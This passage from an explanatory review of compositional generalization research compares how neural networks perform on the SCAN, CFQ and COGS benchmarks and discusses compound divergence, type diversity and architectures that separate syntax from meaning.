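| By input length | 0.062 | 0.380 |
| By output length | 0.176 | 0.437 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.694 to 0.713 | 0.734 to 0.736 |

CFQ's pattern splits are almost the same as a random split by this measure. Splitting by output pattern makes every complete query pattern in the test set new, but nearly all the smaller combinations inside those patterns have occurred in training.

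The jump split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit for an MCD split, because "jump" is in every test command but only one kind of training command. The split therefore changes how common a word is as well as how it combines with others. The "turn left" split, which was much easier for the 2018 networks, has an atom divergence of 0.07, so atom divergence alone can't explain the difference in difficulty. Keysers and colleagues add that the "turn left" split has a lower compound divergence and leaves 94% of the data for training, compared with 63% for the jump split.

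People would struggle to tell the training questions in an MCD split from the test questions by eye. Keysers and colleagues printed 20 random questions from each side of the first CFQ split, and both lists have the same mix of directors, spouses and film titles. But the training queries are on average 73% to 84% as long as the test queries, depending on the split, and only 2% to 8% of the test set's query patterns occur in training. An MCD split therefore also partly tests how well a system handles longer queries and new query patterns.

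Researchers usually choose the network settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the number of layers, by trying several values on a validation set, a further set of held-back examples. Keysers and colleagues advise using a random split for this. If the validation set had the same unusual combinations as the test set, researchers would choose settings that happen to suit those combinations, and information about the test would leak into the model. The score would then show that researchers can adjust an architecture to one known kind of shift, rather than how a finished model handles a shift it wasn't tuned for.

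### Results for three architectures

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks from scratch: an LSTM with attention, a Transformer, and a Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. They tuned the settings on a random split of CFQ, used the same settings for SCAN, and trained each network five times on every split. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches.

| Architecture | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
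| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

The networks scored low on the MCD splits despite ample practice with the individual rules. They trained on about 96,000 questions with nearly the same rule frequencies as the test set, and on a random split a tenth as many questions were enough for more than 95% accuracy. These networks were small and date from 2019, and later systems score far higher on CFQ.

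Keysers and colleagues then made splits with compound divergences from 0 to the maximum in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.81 to 0.88), while the difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. They conclude that compound divergence seems to capture the core of what makes generalization hard for these networks.

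That conclusion goes a little too far. The splits cover the whole range of compound divergence but do not vary length as systematically, so length had less chance to explain the results. The split by output length was also harder than its modest divergence of 0.176 would predict, so length matters in its own right.

Accuracy also varies more across the three CFQ splits than compound divergence does. On the first split, with a divergence of 0.694, the networks scored between 29% and 37%. Their averages over all three splits were below 20%, so they must have scored only around 10% on the other two, where the divergence was 0.713 and 0.704. A difference of one or two hundredths in divergence can't account for a threefold difference in accuracy, so some of the new combinations must be much harder than others. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz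 and Kurimo (2026) even made variants of SCAN on which accuracy rises with compound divergence.

On SCAN, the networks' accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a compound divergence of about 0.2, but on CFQ it did not. Keysers and colleagues relate this difference to grammar size, since SCAN's grammar has 38 rules and CFQ's has 443. At the maximum divergence, however, the scores were lower on SCAN than on CFQ. The SCAN splits have slightly higher divergences and only about 8,000 training commands, so the two columns of MCD scores do not compare the languages fairly.

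Furrer and colleagues recommend MCD splits because they replace a long list of SCAN scores with a single comprehensive one. These splits don't fully settle which network is best, because the LSTM came last on the CFQ splits and first on the SCAN splits. Furrer and colleagues call its lead on SCAN a peculiarity, since it disappears at lower compound divergences.

### What the networks got wrong

The networks' errors were mostly omissions. On the first CFQ split, the networks left a clause out of the query for between 43% and 49% of all test questions, and wrong queries were on average about 20% too short. For example, the best network ignored the word "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer. At least 97% of the outputs were valid SPARQL, so the networks had learned the form of a query well. Exact match also counts a query as wrong if it has the right clauses in another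 order or repeats one, but this affected less than 2% of the test set.

The question about the male film director is among the roughly 5,000 test questions that every network got wrong in every run. The wrong query that Keysers and colleagues print for it has four of the five clauses but lacks the one for ?x0 editing M1, the second film. The query therefore tests whether a man directed both films and edited the first.

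The training set had 1,432 questions of the form "Did someone do X and Y to something?" and 909 of the form "Did someone do X to this and that?", but none that combined two verbs with two objects, as this question does. A learner with a general rule for "and" would need no example of the combined form, since each verb applies to each object. The networks seem to have learned how many clauses each familiar sentence form produces, but not how to multiply those numbers.

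In another case the network added a relation instead of leaving one out. Given the question "What sibling of M0 was M1's parent?", it wrote a query for a sibling of M0 who was a sibling of M1's parent. In the training questions, "sibling of" with a name occurred 2,331 times and a name followed by "'s parent" occurred 1,222 times, but no question began with "What sibling".

Keysers and colleagues believe that a compositional learner should answer both questions correctly after training on this set. That seems reasonable, but they report no human scores, so CFQ has no counterpart to the experiments in which Lake and colleagues tested people on an invented language.

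### More data and more rules

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ levelled off at around 80,000 training questions, and suggested that more data might not be enough. Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ, tested this with datasets of up to 9.9 million questions, 41 times as many as CFQ. They skipped the grounding step because querying Freebase millions of times was too slow, so their questions contain only placeholders and are more often absurd. A sample of 50 from a dataset with nearly the same rules as CFQ had six implausible questions, twice as many as CFQ. One was about somebody who is the parent, child, sibling and spouse of the same art director. Each question still has exactly one correct query, and a Transformer's errors fell in much the same way with grounded and ungrounded data.

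They trained a small Transformer for 500,000 steps, compared with 35,000 in the original experiments, on up to 36 different splits at each level of compound divergence. The table gives its error rate in per cent.

| Compound divergence | 10,314 training questions | 103,132 | 1,031,270 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 83.8 | 60.7 | 22.4 |
| 0.6 | 97.9 | 86.1 | 43.6 |

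More data kept helping with new combinations well past the point where the original curves had flattened. At a divergence of 0.6, the error rate halved as the data grew from 100,000 to a million questions, while on a random split it had stopped falling. The longer training probably helped too, by giving the network time to use the extra data.

But the improvement takes a lot of data. With a million questions and a compound divergence of only 0.2, the network still made eight times as many errors as on a random split with the same amount of data. At a divergence of 0.6, it got 44% of the questions wrong after a hundredfold increase in data, even though a few hundred rules describe the language completely.

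The same table shows that compound divergence is a poor guide to how hard a split is unless the size of the training set is also given. At a divergence of 0.6, the error rate ranged from 98% to 44% depending on the amount of training data. The measure depends on the proportions of compounds and not on the number of examples, so a split of ten thousand questions and a split of a million can have the same value.

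Tsarkov and colleagues also varied the number of rules, this time with random splits. They extended a grammar close to CFQ's from 412 rules to 799. The error rate fell as the training set grew and then levelled off, but the final rate was about three times as high with the larger grammar. Extra data made up for only part of the difference.

The type of rule added affected the difficulty of the dataset more than the number of rules. Tsarkov and colleagues separate leaf rules, which add words and the Freebase facts behind them, from non-leaf rules, which add sentence constructions such as "Who played M3 in M2". One extended dataset had 187 more leaf grammar rules and four more non-leaf ones, and covered about 26 times as many possible questions as the starting dataset. Another had two more leaf rules and 15 more non-leaf ones, and covered 1.28 times as many. The second was considerably harder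 for the Transformer, and nearly as hard as the dataset with all the additions, even though the test questions came from the same distribution as the training questions.

Tsarkov and colleagues also tested whether questions from a related subject can replace questions from the target one. They kept the test set on the small grammar and trained on a fixed number of matching questions plus up to 8 million from a larger grammar. The additions helped when there were 10,000 matching questions, but with 100,000, adding far more related questions than matching ones raised the error rate because the training set increasingly differed from the test set. Repeating the matching questions until they made up half of the training data mostly removed the harm, although the gains remained limited. The network was evidently sensitive to the proportions of its training data as well as the information in it.

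### Generated English and the choice of rules

CFQ is closer to real use than SCAN, but its English questions come from a grammar of 211 rules rather than from people seeking answers. One of the more complex questions is whether a screenwriter's parent executive produced, edited, directed and wrote five named films. The language covers possessives, adjectives, relative clauses, the passive and "and", but not negation, comparison or words like "every" and "most". A network could therefore score 100% on CFQ and still misread a question with negation, such as "Which directors never worked with M0?".

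Two other simplifications make the task easier than real question answering. Keysers and colleagues replaced every name with a code such as M0 in both the question and the query, so the network doesn't have to recognise that "The Voyeur" is a film title or find the right entry for it in Freebase. They also avoided ambiguity by making each name refer to one entity and giving each question only one possible structure. Real questions are often ambiguous. For example, "films by directors from France and Italy" might mean films by two groups of directors or only by people with ties to both countries. These choices are sensible for a test of composition because they remove other reasons for failure, but they also mean that a CFQ score doesn't measure how well a network identifies entities or resolves ambiguity.

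Compound divergence depends on how the grammar is written. Different rules could produce the same questions, and the same split would then have different atoms and compounds and probably a different compound divergence. Scores on two MCD splits are therefore easiest to compare when both splits come from the same rules.

Questions written by people usually come with no record of rules, so *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) defines atoms and compounds from the output alone, where the structure is explicit. In a query about the longest river, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The method starts from a random split and swaps examples between the training and test sets to raise the compound divergence. It requires each atom to occur at least once in training, a weaker condition than an atom divergence of 0.02. An atom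 can still be rare in training and common in the test, so a low score could come partly from unfamiliar words, as it could on the jump split. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) keeps the stricter atom limit in a dataset of 8,766 examples that combine several types of input, but its compound divergence is only just above 0.6.

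## Why networks trained from scratch fail these tests

A network may fail on SCAN or CFQ because its architecture is unsuitable, because it had too little of the right training data, or because the output format makes the task harder. To choose between these explanations, researchers need a benchmark that tests different kinds of new combination separately. Much of the evidence comes from COGS, the Compositional Generalization Challenge based on Semantic Interpretation.

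### Words and structures in COGS

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, trained networks to translate English sentences into logical forms, which are formulas for what the sentences mean. In their notation, "A hedgehog saw the cake" becomes:

```
*cake(x_4); hedgehog(x_1) AND see.agent(x_2, x_1) AND see.theme(x_2, x_4)
```

Each number is a word's position, counting from zero, so x_1 is the hedgehog and x_4 is the cake. The asterisk marks a noun with "the". The agent is the one who sees, and the theme is what the agent sees.

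The training set has 24,155 examples, and the test has 21 cases with 1,000 sentences each. Most cases need lexical generalization, which means using a known word in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but an object in the test, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

Three cases need structural generalization, the use of a known phrase structure in a new position. In one, training sentences attach prepositional phrases only to objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", while test sentences attach them to subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". In the other two, test sentences nest clauses or prepositional phrases three to twelve levels deep, while training sentences nest them at most two levels deep. SLOG, a later extension by Li and colleagues (2023), adds more structural cases, including prepositional phrases attached to indirect objects.

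The networks scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences from the training distribution. On the 21 cases, a Transformer averaged 35%, an ordinary LSTM 32%, and an LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions 16%. The table shows the Transformer's percentage accuracy on some of the cases when training included one example of each tested word and when it included 100.

| Case | 1 example | 100 examples |
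| --- | --- | --- |
| Verb known in the active, tested in the passive | 99 | 99 |
| Common noun known as object, tested as subject | 87 | 86 |
| Common noun known as subject, tested as object | 31 | 86 |
| Common noun known only as a single word, tested as subject | 17 | 83 |
| Name known only as a single word, tested as subject | 0 | 24 |
| Prepositional phrase known on objects, tested on subjects | 0 | 0 |
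| Deeper nesting of clauses | 0 | 0 |
| Deeper nesting of prepositional phrases | 0 | 0 |

Kim and Linzen conclude that combining structures is harder for networks than putting words in new places. The networks did score worst on the structural cases, but they also scored zero on some lexical cases when given a single example. Extra examples helped with those lexical cases but not with the structural ones. Every extra example concerned an individual word, so the experiment didn't test whether more structural data would help.

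The nesting cases are also hard to interpret. Deeply nested sentences are long, so their logical forms contain position numbers that never occurred in training, and a network trained from scratch has had no practice writing them. Moisio and colleagues consider both nesting cases practically impossible for that reason. Kim and Linzen checked for this problem and found that only 0.5% of the wrong outputs were correct except for the numbers, while 90.3% ended too early. The numbers were clearly not the only obstacle, but getting the structure right would not have been enough. The evidence for a specifically structural weakness therefore comes mainly from the prepositional phrases attached to subjects.

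### Architecture and training settings

The most common explanation is the networks' architecture. Kim and Linzen suggest that a network would need a stronger bias towards structure than Transformers and LSTMs have. Yao and Koller make a similar claim in the title of their 2022 paper, *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. On this view, a network can learn a sentence pattern with a gap for a noun and put any noun in the gap without learning that a longer phrase could go there too.

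Before blaming the architecture, researchers have to rule out poor training. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) found that an ordinary Transformer could score 81% on COGS instead of 35%. Much of the difference came from early stopping. Kim and Linzen had ended training when the network stopped improving on held-back sentences from the training distribution. Since those sentences were easy, training often ended while accuracy on the new combinations was still rising. Turning off early stopping in the original code raised the score to 65%. Other changes, such as rescaling the numbers that represent words and positions, accounted for the rest of the gain. The original setup was also erratic, and changing one random seed lowered its score to 2.5%.

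A bigger network did not solve the problem. Kim and Linzen's largest Transformer, with about five times as many weights, averaged 20%, with a standard deviation of 26 points across runs.

The Transformer could have improved to 81% without learning structural generalization. Eighteen of the 21 cases are not structural, so a network could score 86% while failing every sentence in the other three. When Moisio and colleagues trained a Transformer with settings that later researchers had tuned for COGS, it still scored 0.0% on prepositional phrases attached to subjects. Better settings raised the average on CFQ's MCD splits only from 19% to 20%.

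These results complicate the advice from Keysers and colleagues to choose a network's settings on a random split. Csordás and colleagues found that scores on a random split give too little information to choose good settings. On COGS, three ways of scaling the embeddings all reached 100% on sentences from the training distribution, but their scores on new combinations ranged from 62% to 80%. Csordás and colleagues recommend a separate validation set with new combinations that are easier than those in the test. This would help researchers find good settings, but it would also tune the network to a known kind of shift, which Keysers and colleagues wanted to avoid.

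### Stopping too early and the missing template

Networks often end their outputs too soon on both COGS and SCAN's length split. A network ends its output by writing an end marker, and it learns when to do this from the training outputs. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested whether learning to write this marker damages the rest of the network's output.

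Researchers trained some networks with an end-of-sequence marker and some without it. To compare them fairly, they prevented all the networks from stopping and cut each output at the correct length. Under these conditions, an LSTM trained with the marker got 18% of the commands right on SCAN's length split, and one trained without it got 61%. In the LSTM trained with the marker, the hidden state stopped changing once the marker became the most likely next symbol. When forced to continue, it tended to repeat its last action or write unrelated ones.

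The 61% overstates how well the LSTM generalized, though. Newman and colleagues observed that the LSTM without the marker often succeeded by repeating its last few actions until the tester cut it off at the correct length. This works well for "thrice", because a network that has carried out "jump around left" twice only has to keep going. Removing the marker also raised the score from 68% to 98% in one condition of an artificial bracket-closing task, with sequences ten times longer than those in training, but it brought no consistent gain on German-to-English translation.

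For Transformers, Csordás and colleagues trace much of the stopping problem to how the network represents positions. A standard Transformer adds a code for the absolute position, such as "17th symbol", to each symbol's representation. If no training output has more than 22 actions, the network has never used the codes for later positions. Relative encoding instead represents the distance between two symbols, such as "three places back", and most of the distances in a long output also occur in the shorter training outputs.

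Relative positions made a large difference on versions of SCAN with longer training outputs, but not on the original length split. Newman and colleagues point to the template "walk around left thrice" (with any of the four ordinary verbs and either direction), which the original length limit keeps out of training. About 80% of the test commands contain this template (3,144 of 3,920, counted from SCAN's grammar).

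The table shows the effect of adding longer outputs to the training set. The second and third columns are counts from the grammar. The last column gives the median accuracy that Csordás and colleagues report for a Universal Transformer with relative positions.

| Longest training output | Training commands with the template | Test commands without it | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 actions | 0 | 19.8% | 20% |
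| 24 actions | 8 | 12.5% | 12% |
| 25 actions | 200 | 6.1% | 71% |
| 26 actions | 712 | 7.3% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the network's accuracy is almost exactly the share of test commands that do not contain the template. This suggests that it got nearly all the long commands right except those that need "around" and "thrice" together. With a few hundred examples of the template in training, it could handle those too, even in outputs almost twice as long as any it had trained on. So the length split mostly tests a combination missing from training, and a network with suitable position codes can fail it even if it has little trouble with length.

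On a split of CFQ by output length, relative position encodings raised a Universal Transformer's score only from 77% to 81%, and they made almost no difference on the MCD splits. Position encodings are evidently not the main reason that networks often leave clauses out of their MCD queries.

### How extra verbs make "jump" learnable

SCAN's training data may also give a network too little evidence about what kind of word "jump" is. In the jump split, the only ordinary verbs that appear in longer commands are "walk", "look" and "run". A network can learn these as three separate cases without learning a general category of verbs that would include "jump".

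Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, tested this by adding new verbs, such as "swim" and "clap", that follow the same rules as "walk". They removed other examples to keep the training set from growing. "Jump" still appeared in training only as a one-word command, and the test stayed the same. As they added verbs, the accuracy of both a Transformer and an LSTM improved until it was nearly perfect. With enough verbs, a Transformer could do well with only 2,000 training examples.

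The networks' word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, suggest how this works. Lake and Baroni's network represented "jump" quite differently from the other verbs, but in networks trained on more verbs, the embedding of "jump" was closer to theirs.

Patel and colleagues separated learning the rules from learning where a new word belongs. They trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, and then continued training on the original SCAN data. When all the weights could change, the network did very poorly on "jump". When they froze the main part of the network and trained only the word embeddings and the output layer, its accuracy was almost perfect. The rules learned from 50 verbs were therefore general enough for "jump", but further training of all the weights on only three verbs destroyed that generality.

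The extra verbs also need to appear in enough different commands. In one training set, 10% of the verbs appeared in 500 longer commands each, 30% in ten, and the rest in one. Networks trained on this set did poorly, even though it contained many verbs. Networks trained on more even distributions did well. This matters because ordinary language also has a few common words and many rare ones.

Patel and colleagues also confirmed the earlier explanation for why "turn left" is so much easier than "jump". They kept the original verbs but changed the correct action for "jump" from JUMP to WALK, in both training and testing. "Jump" was still a new word in longer commands, but the network now had plenty of practice producing its action in the outputs for such commands, and a Transformer's score rose to nearly perfect.

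The shortage of verbs may explain part of the difference between SCAN and COGS. In some COGS cases, a verb, noun or name appears in training only on its own, outside any sentence. For these cases, Patel and colleagues count 80 verbs, 40 common nouns and 20 names that serve as examples of how such words are used. Accuracy fell when they removed some of these words and kept the training set the same size.

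In a related experiment, Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025, *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality ?*) wrote a program that finds recurring patterns in SCAN's training commands and replaces some words with numbered slots, in both the command and its answer. A standard Transformer trained on this version scored 47.8% on the jump split, but only about 20% on "around right". Some patterns were misleading. For example, the program could treat "turn around right" and "walk around right" as one pattern, although "turn" adds no action of its own. Even so, the gap between the two splits suggests that making verbs interchangeable helps less when the missing combination involves "around" and a direction.

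### Position numbers in the logical forms

If extra verbs help a network handle a new verb, extra kinds of phrase might help it handle a new structure. This idea grew out of a dispute over the notation in COGS. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that COGS is meant to test whether a network can work out meanings, but in practice tests whether it can write one particular notation. They identify details of that notation that strongly affect the scores.

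In "Noah ate the cake on the plate", "cake" is the fourth word and gets the number 3, counting from zero. In "The cake on the table burned", where the prepositional phrase modifies the subject, "cake" is the second word and gets the number 1. Training sentences never attach a prepositional phrase to the subject, so the part of the logical form that describes the phrase almost never contains low numbers like x_1 and never comes first. A network can learn both patterns from the training data, but neither holds in the test.

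Wu and colleagues broke these regularities by inserting filler words such as "um", which shift the numbers, and by moving some objects to the front of the sentence, as in "The box in the tent Emma was sold". They did not add any subjects with prepositional phrases. According to Moisio and colleagues, these changes raised accuracy on the structural case from 0% to 20.5%. So the notation explains some of the failures, but a network that had learned what a noun phrase is should have improved more.

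Wu and colleagues also added participial phrases, such as "painting the spaceship" in "A man painting the spaceship froze". These raised accuracy to 24.7% when they had their own label in the logical form, and to 82.7% when they had the same label as prepositional phrases. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the shared label lets the network treat "painting" as another preposition, one that does occur in subjects during training. The network then needs only lexical generalization, since it just has to put the known words "on" and "in" in a familiar structure.

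The gain to 24.7% is harder to explain, and Moisio and colleagues designed an experiment to find its source. If the new phrases helped by changing the position numbers in subjects, they should help just as much when they appear only in subjects. When they repeated the original experiment, with the phrases in both subjects and objects, accuracy was 32.0%, with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points across runs. With the phrases only in subjects, accuracy was 0.2%. Even with that much variation, position numbers can't easily account for a difference this large. The network seems to have needed examples showing that a phrase which can follow an object can also follow a subject.

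### Type diversity

Moisio and colleagues explain these results by what they call type diversity. A grammar has types, such as verb and noun phrase, and rules, called constructors, that build something of each type. One constructor builds simple noun phrases from a noun and a word like "a" or "the", giving "a cat" and "the mice". Another adds a prepositional phrase, giving "a cat on a mat". The type diversity of noun phrases is the number of constructors that build them. Adding a rule for relative clauses ("a cat that slept") increases this number, but adding nouns to the dictionary doesn't.

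A single word also counts as a constructor, so adding verbs to SCAN increased the type diversity of verbs. COGS has about 400 common nouns but only three ways to build a noun phrase: a simple noun, a noun with a prepositional phrase, and a name. On this account, structural cases in COGS are harder because the network has far fewer examples of how structures behave than of how words behave.

The account also predicts that a network is more likely to treat subjects and objects as open to the same phrases if several kinds of noun phrase occur in both positions in its training data. It should then be more likely to accept a prepositional phrase in a subject, even if the training data contains such phrases only in objects.

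Moisio and colleagues tested this by adding constructions to COGS one after another and training Transformers from 12 random starting points on each version. No version's training data contained a prepositional phrase attached to a subject. Each row of the table includes all the additions above it.

| Addition to the training set | Accuracy on the structural case |
| --- | --- |
| More sentences of the original kinds | 1.7% |
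| Participial phrases in subjects ("a dog eating a bone") | 6.2% |
| Participial phrases in objects too | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses | 55.4% |
| Plural nouns | 69.3% |
| Seven more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two artificial noun-phrase constructions | 92.4% |

The first row controls for the amount of data. It has 60% more sentences than the original training set, as many as the last version. The extra sentences did not help. The tenses also serve as a control, because they vary the verbs but not the noun phrases. They added only four points, less than half the standard deviation between runs.

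The ordinary English constructions brought accuracy to about 70%. Adding artificial phrases then raised it to 92.4%, but this last gain is weaker evidence. The phrases use invented words in patterns like "the dog a2 a deck", where "a2" replaces a preposition. Moisio and colleagues count the test as structural because the invented words have different labels in the logical form from real prepositions. But the word order and most of the logical form are the same as for "the dog on a deck", so the final score may overstate how much the network had to generalize. Because the additions are cumulative, the table also doesn't show how much relative clauses, for example, would help on their own.

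To compare words and structures more directly, Moisio and colleagues made 120 variants of SCAN's training data. They varied the number of verbs, the number of patterns like "opposite left" that combine a verb with a direction, and the number of invented patterns that repeat or reorder three phrases. For each type, they included one item in only a single simple training example, then tested the network on longer commands containing that item. Accuracy rose from between 0% and 3% when the training data had few items of the same type to between 60% and 90% when it had more. The rise was similar for the verb and the two structures.

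This is good evidence that Transformers have no general difficulty with structures. But each structure in these variants has its own keyword, such as "opposite" or the invented word "avaa", so a network can learn a new structure partly as the meaning of a new word. English has no equally reliable marker for a long subject.

Diversity can also lower accuracy when the size of the training set is fixed. When Moisio and colleagues added 90 direction patterns to data with 90 extra verbs, accuracy on "jump" fell from 93% to 76% because the network had fewer examples of each verb. When the data contained few verbs, the extra patterns helped slightly.

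The gains were smaller on SLOG, which has a wider range of structures. Greater diversity and several notation changes together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. Extra noun phrases raised accuracy on one kind of nested sentence from almost zero to about 80%, but only from 0.0% to 1.8% on relative clauses attached to subjects. Type diversity therefore can't be the whole explanation.

Some of SLOG's remaining difficulty came from the notation. The correct logical form for a question such as "Whom did a boy return a jacket to?" has one question mark, in the recipient's place. Networks trained on the original order of terms wrote more than one question mark in 63.2% of their answers to such questions. When Moisio and colleagues changed the order so that the jacket came before the verb's participants, the figure fell to 18.1%. The network had already introduced the jacket by the time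 it had to name what the boy returned, so it was less likely to put a question mark there.

### Two opposite correlations with compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues found that accuracy on CFQ falls as compound divergence rises. Moisio and colleagues found that accuracy on their SCAN variants rose with compound divergence, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. The two studies changed different things, although Moisio and colleagues present the results as contradictory.

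Keysers and colleagues split one fixed collection of questions into training and test sets in different ways. A higher divergence meant that more of the test depended on combinations that were rare or absent in training. Moisio and colleagues kept the test set the same and added to the training set verbs and patterns that never occur in the test. The network had to make the same inference about "jump" as before, but with more evidence for it.

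Compound divergence compares proportions, so both adding new material to the training set and removing combinations from it can raise the divergence. Suppose the training and test sets start out identical, and then someone adds so much new material to the training set that each test combination's share of it falls to a tenth of what it was. By the CFQ formula, the divergence rises from 0 to about 0.21, even though the training set still contains every test combination. Removing combinations from the training set can produce the same divergence but have the opposite effect on a network.

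So both correlations can be correct. In the SCAN variants, type diversity raised both accuracy and compound divergence, and there is no evidence that the divergence itself helped. These variants would not qualify as MCD splits, which keep atom divergence at or below 0.02, because their atom divergence rose too.

The results count against the broader claim by Keysers and colleagues that compound divergence captures the core of the difficulty. Moisio and colleagues point out that compound divergence can measure either how much generalization a test needs or how broadly the training data supports that generalization, and conclude that it is too vague for general use. That seems right for comparisons between different training sets, but the measure still works reasonably well for ranking splits of the same dataset, which is how Keysers and colleagues used it.

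### Whether the tests are fair

A generalization test is reasonable only if the training data gives a learner some basis for the right answer. Moisio and colleagues describe a strict version of this requirement, proposed by Geiger and colleagues (2019). It considers a learner that works through a sentence piece by piece and looks up each combination in a table of those it has met. A training set is fair if it gives this learner everything it needs for the test. New words are allowed if their logical forms have the same shape as familiar ones, so testing "hedgehog" in object position is fair. A noun with a prepositional phrase has a logical form of a different shape, so testing it as a subject is unfair if it never occurs there in training. All three structural cases in COGS are unfair by this standard.

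According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) go further and call the subject case ill-posed. They show that it becomes easy if the training data includes some of the test sentences, or if a pretrained model was exposed to the structure elsewhere. They also show that a lexical case becomes harder when the tested word behaves less like other words of its kind. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that the structural case is harder. They add that Geiger and colleagues' definition describes one way a test can be fair but doesn't rule out others.

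The main argument for keeping the structural cases is that people can understand a sentence whose subject has a structure they have never met before, so it seems reasonable to expect the same of a model that is supposed to generalize as people do. But people have an advantage in this comparison, because they hear examples in childhood that COGS does not give a network. Kim and Linzen found 13 statements with a prepositional phrase on the subject in a collection of speech to children, compared with more than 100 with one on the object. The children also heard fragments such as "a disk from a game".

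*Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* (Kim and Smolensky, 2024) therefore tested people under conditions closer to those of COGS. English-speaking adults learned an artificial language in which modifiers appeared in only one position, then had to produce sentences of their own. They tended to put modifiers in new positions as well, even when their knowledge of English should have made those structures seem implausible.

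The adults' results are good evidence against the claim that nobody could be expected to generalize in this way. They don't show that the training data alone determines the answer, because the adults already knew a language in which subjects and objects are largely interchangeable. A network trained from scratch has to learn this from the examples or have it built into its architecture.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, identify which assumptions each COGS case needs. They recorded which words and sentence structures occur in the training data, then counted how many test sentences the data would allow if a learner ignored certain distinctions. They did not train a network. Without any such assumption, the data allows about 88% to 90% of the sentences in cases where a verb changes form, for example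 from active to passive. For a noun in a new role, as with "hedgehog", it allows none. If the learner treats the different roles in a sentence as interchangeable and ignores how deeply each phrase is nested, the figure rises to nearly 100%.

The same assumption allows 92% of the sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject. By this analysis, the supposedly fair lexical case and the supposedly unfair structural case depend on nearly the same idea, that whatever can fill one role can fill another. But the assumption allows only 22% of the sentences with more deeply nested prepositional phrases. To allow nearly all of those, the learner must also treat "in", "on" and "beside" as the same relation, which Maeda and colleagues consider too crude. Their method takes the roles from the logical forms and leaves the researcher to choose the assumptions, so it can't show whether a network would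 find them. It does make it difficult to reject the subject case as unfair while accepting the hedgehog case.

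## Architectures and training methods built to pass the tests

A network trained from scratch has no built-in assumption that whatever can fill one role in a sentence can fill another. Researchers have added such assumptions through the architecture, the training examples and the training objective. The resulting systems pass many tests that ordinary networks fail, but each has limits.

### Separating word meaning from word order

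In an ordinary encoder-decoder, the same vectors encode both a word's meaning and its role in the command. A network trained on "jump" only as a one-word command can therefore learn to tie the action JUMP to one-word commands. In *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) used separate streams for meaning and syntax. The first turns each word into a vector without any information about the other words. The second, an LSTM, reads the whole command but only determines which word the decoder attends to at each step. The action comes from the first stream. They call the design syntactic attention and took the idea from research suggesting that the brain has partly separate systems for syntax and word meaning.

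Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, give each word two learned vectors, a primitive vector for its action and a function vector for its role. During training, they penalise large vectors and add random noise to them, which leaves little room for information the network doesn't need. The network handles "jump twice" as follows:

1. It looks up both vectors for "jump", for "twice" and for a marker at the end of the command.
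2. The function vectors go into a sequence-to-sequence network that chooses positions in the command instead of writing actions. From "walk twice" and "run twice", it has learned to choose the first position, the first position again, and then the end marker.
3. If the function vector for "jump" is close enough to the one for "walk", the network chooses the same positions.
4. At each step, a single layer turns the primitive vector at the chosen position into an action. The first position holds "jump", so the output is JUMP JUMP.

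The one-word command is enough to teach the network that the primitive vector for "jump" stands for JUMP. The third step is the most likely to fail, because nothing in the training data requires "jump" and "walk" to have similar function vectors. When Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty and noise from the function vectors, accuracy on the jump split fell from 98.8% to 29.5%.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that a network with separate representations of syntax and meaning generalizes to the "jump" commands if both representations carry as little information as possible and the network still gets its training examples right. Under these conditions, all action words have the same syntactic vector. The proof does not guarantee that training will reach this state. Russin, Jo and colleagues trained their network 25 times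 on the jump split and got a median accuracy of 91.0% but a mean of 78.4%, because most runs were nearly perfect and some failed badly.

Both designs scored about as low as ordinary networks on SCAN's length split. Primitive substitution also scored only about 7% on CFQ's MCD splits.

Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested their network on the nonsense-word task that Lake and colleagues had given to people, and announced that a machine had beaten humans at learning from a few examples. The network scored 95.0% on the eight instructions that used the isolated word, compared with 82.8% for people, but on all ten instructions it scored 76.0% and people scored 84.3%. Both of the network's scores equal an average of 7.6 correct instructions, so it must have got the other two wrong in every run. Those two require new sentence structures, which the design does not address.

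### Building in a stack machine

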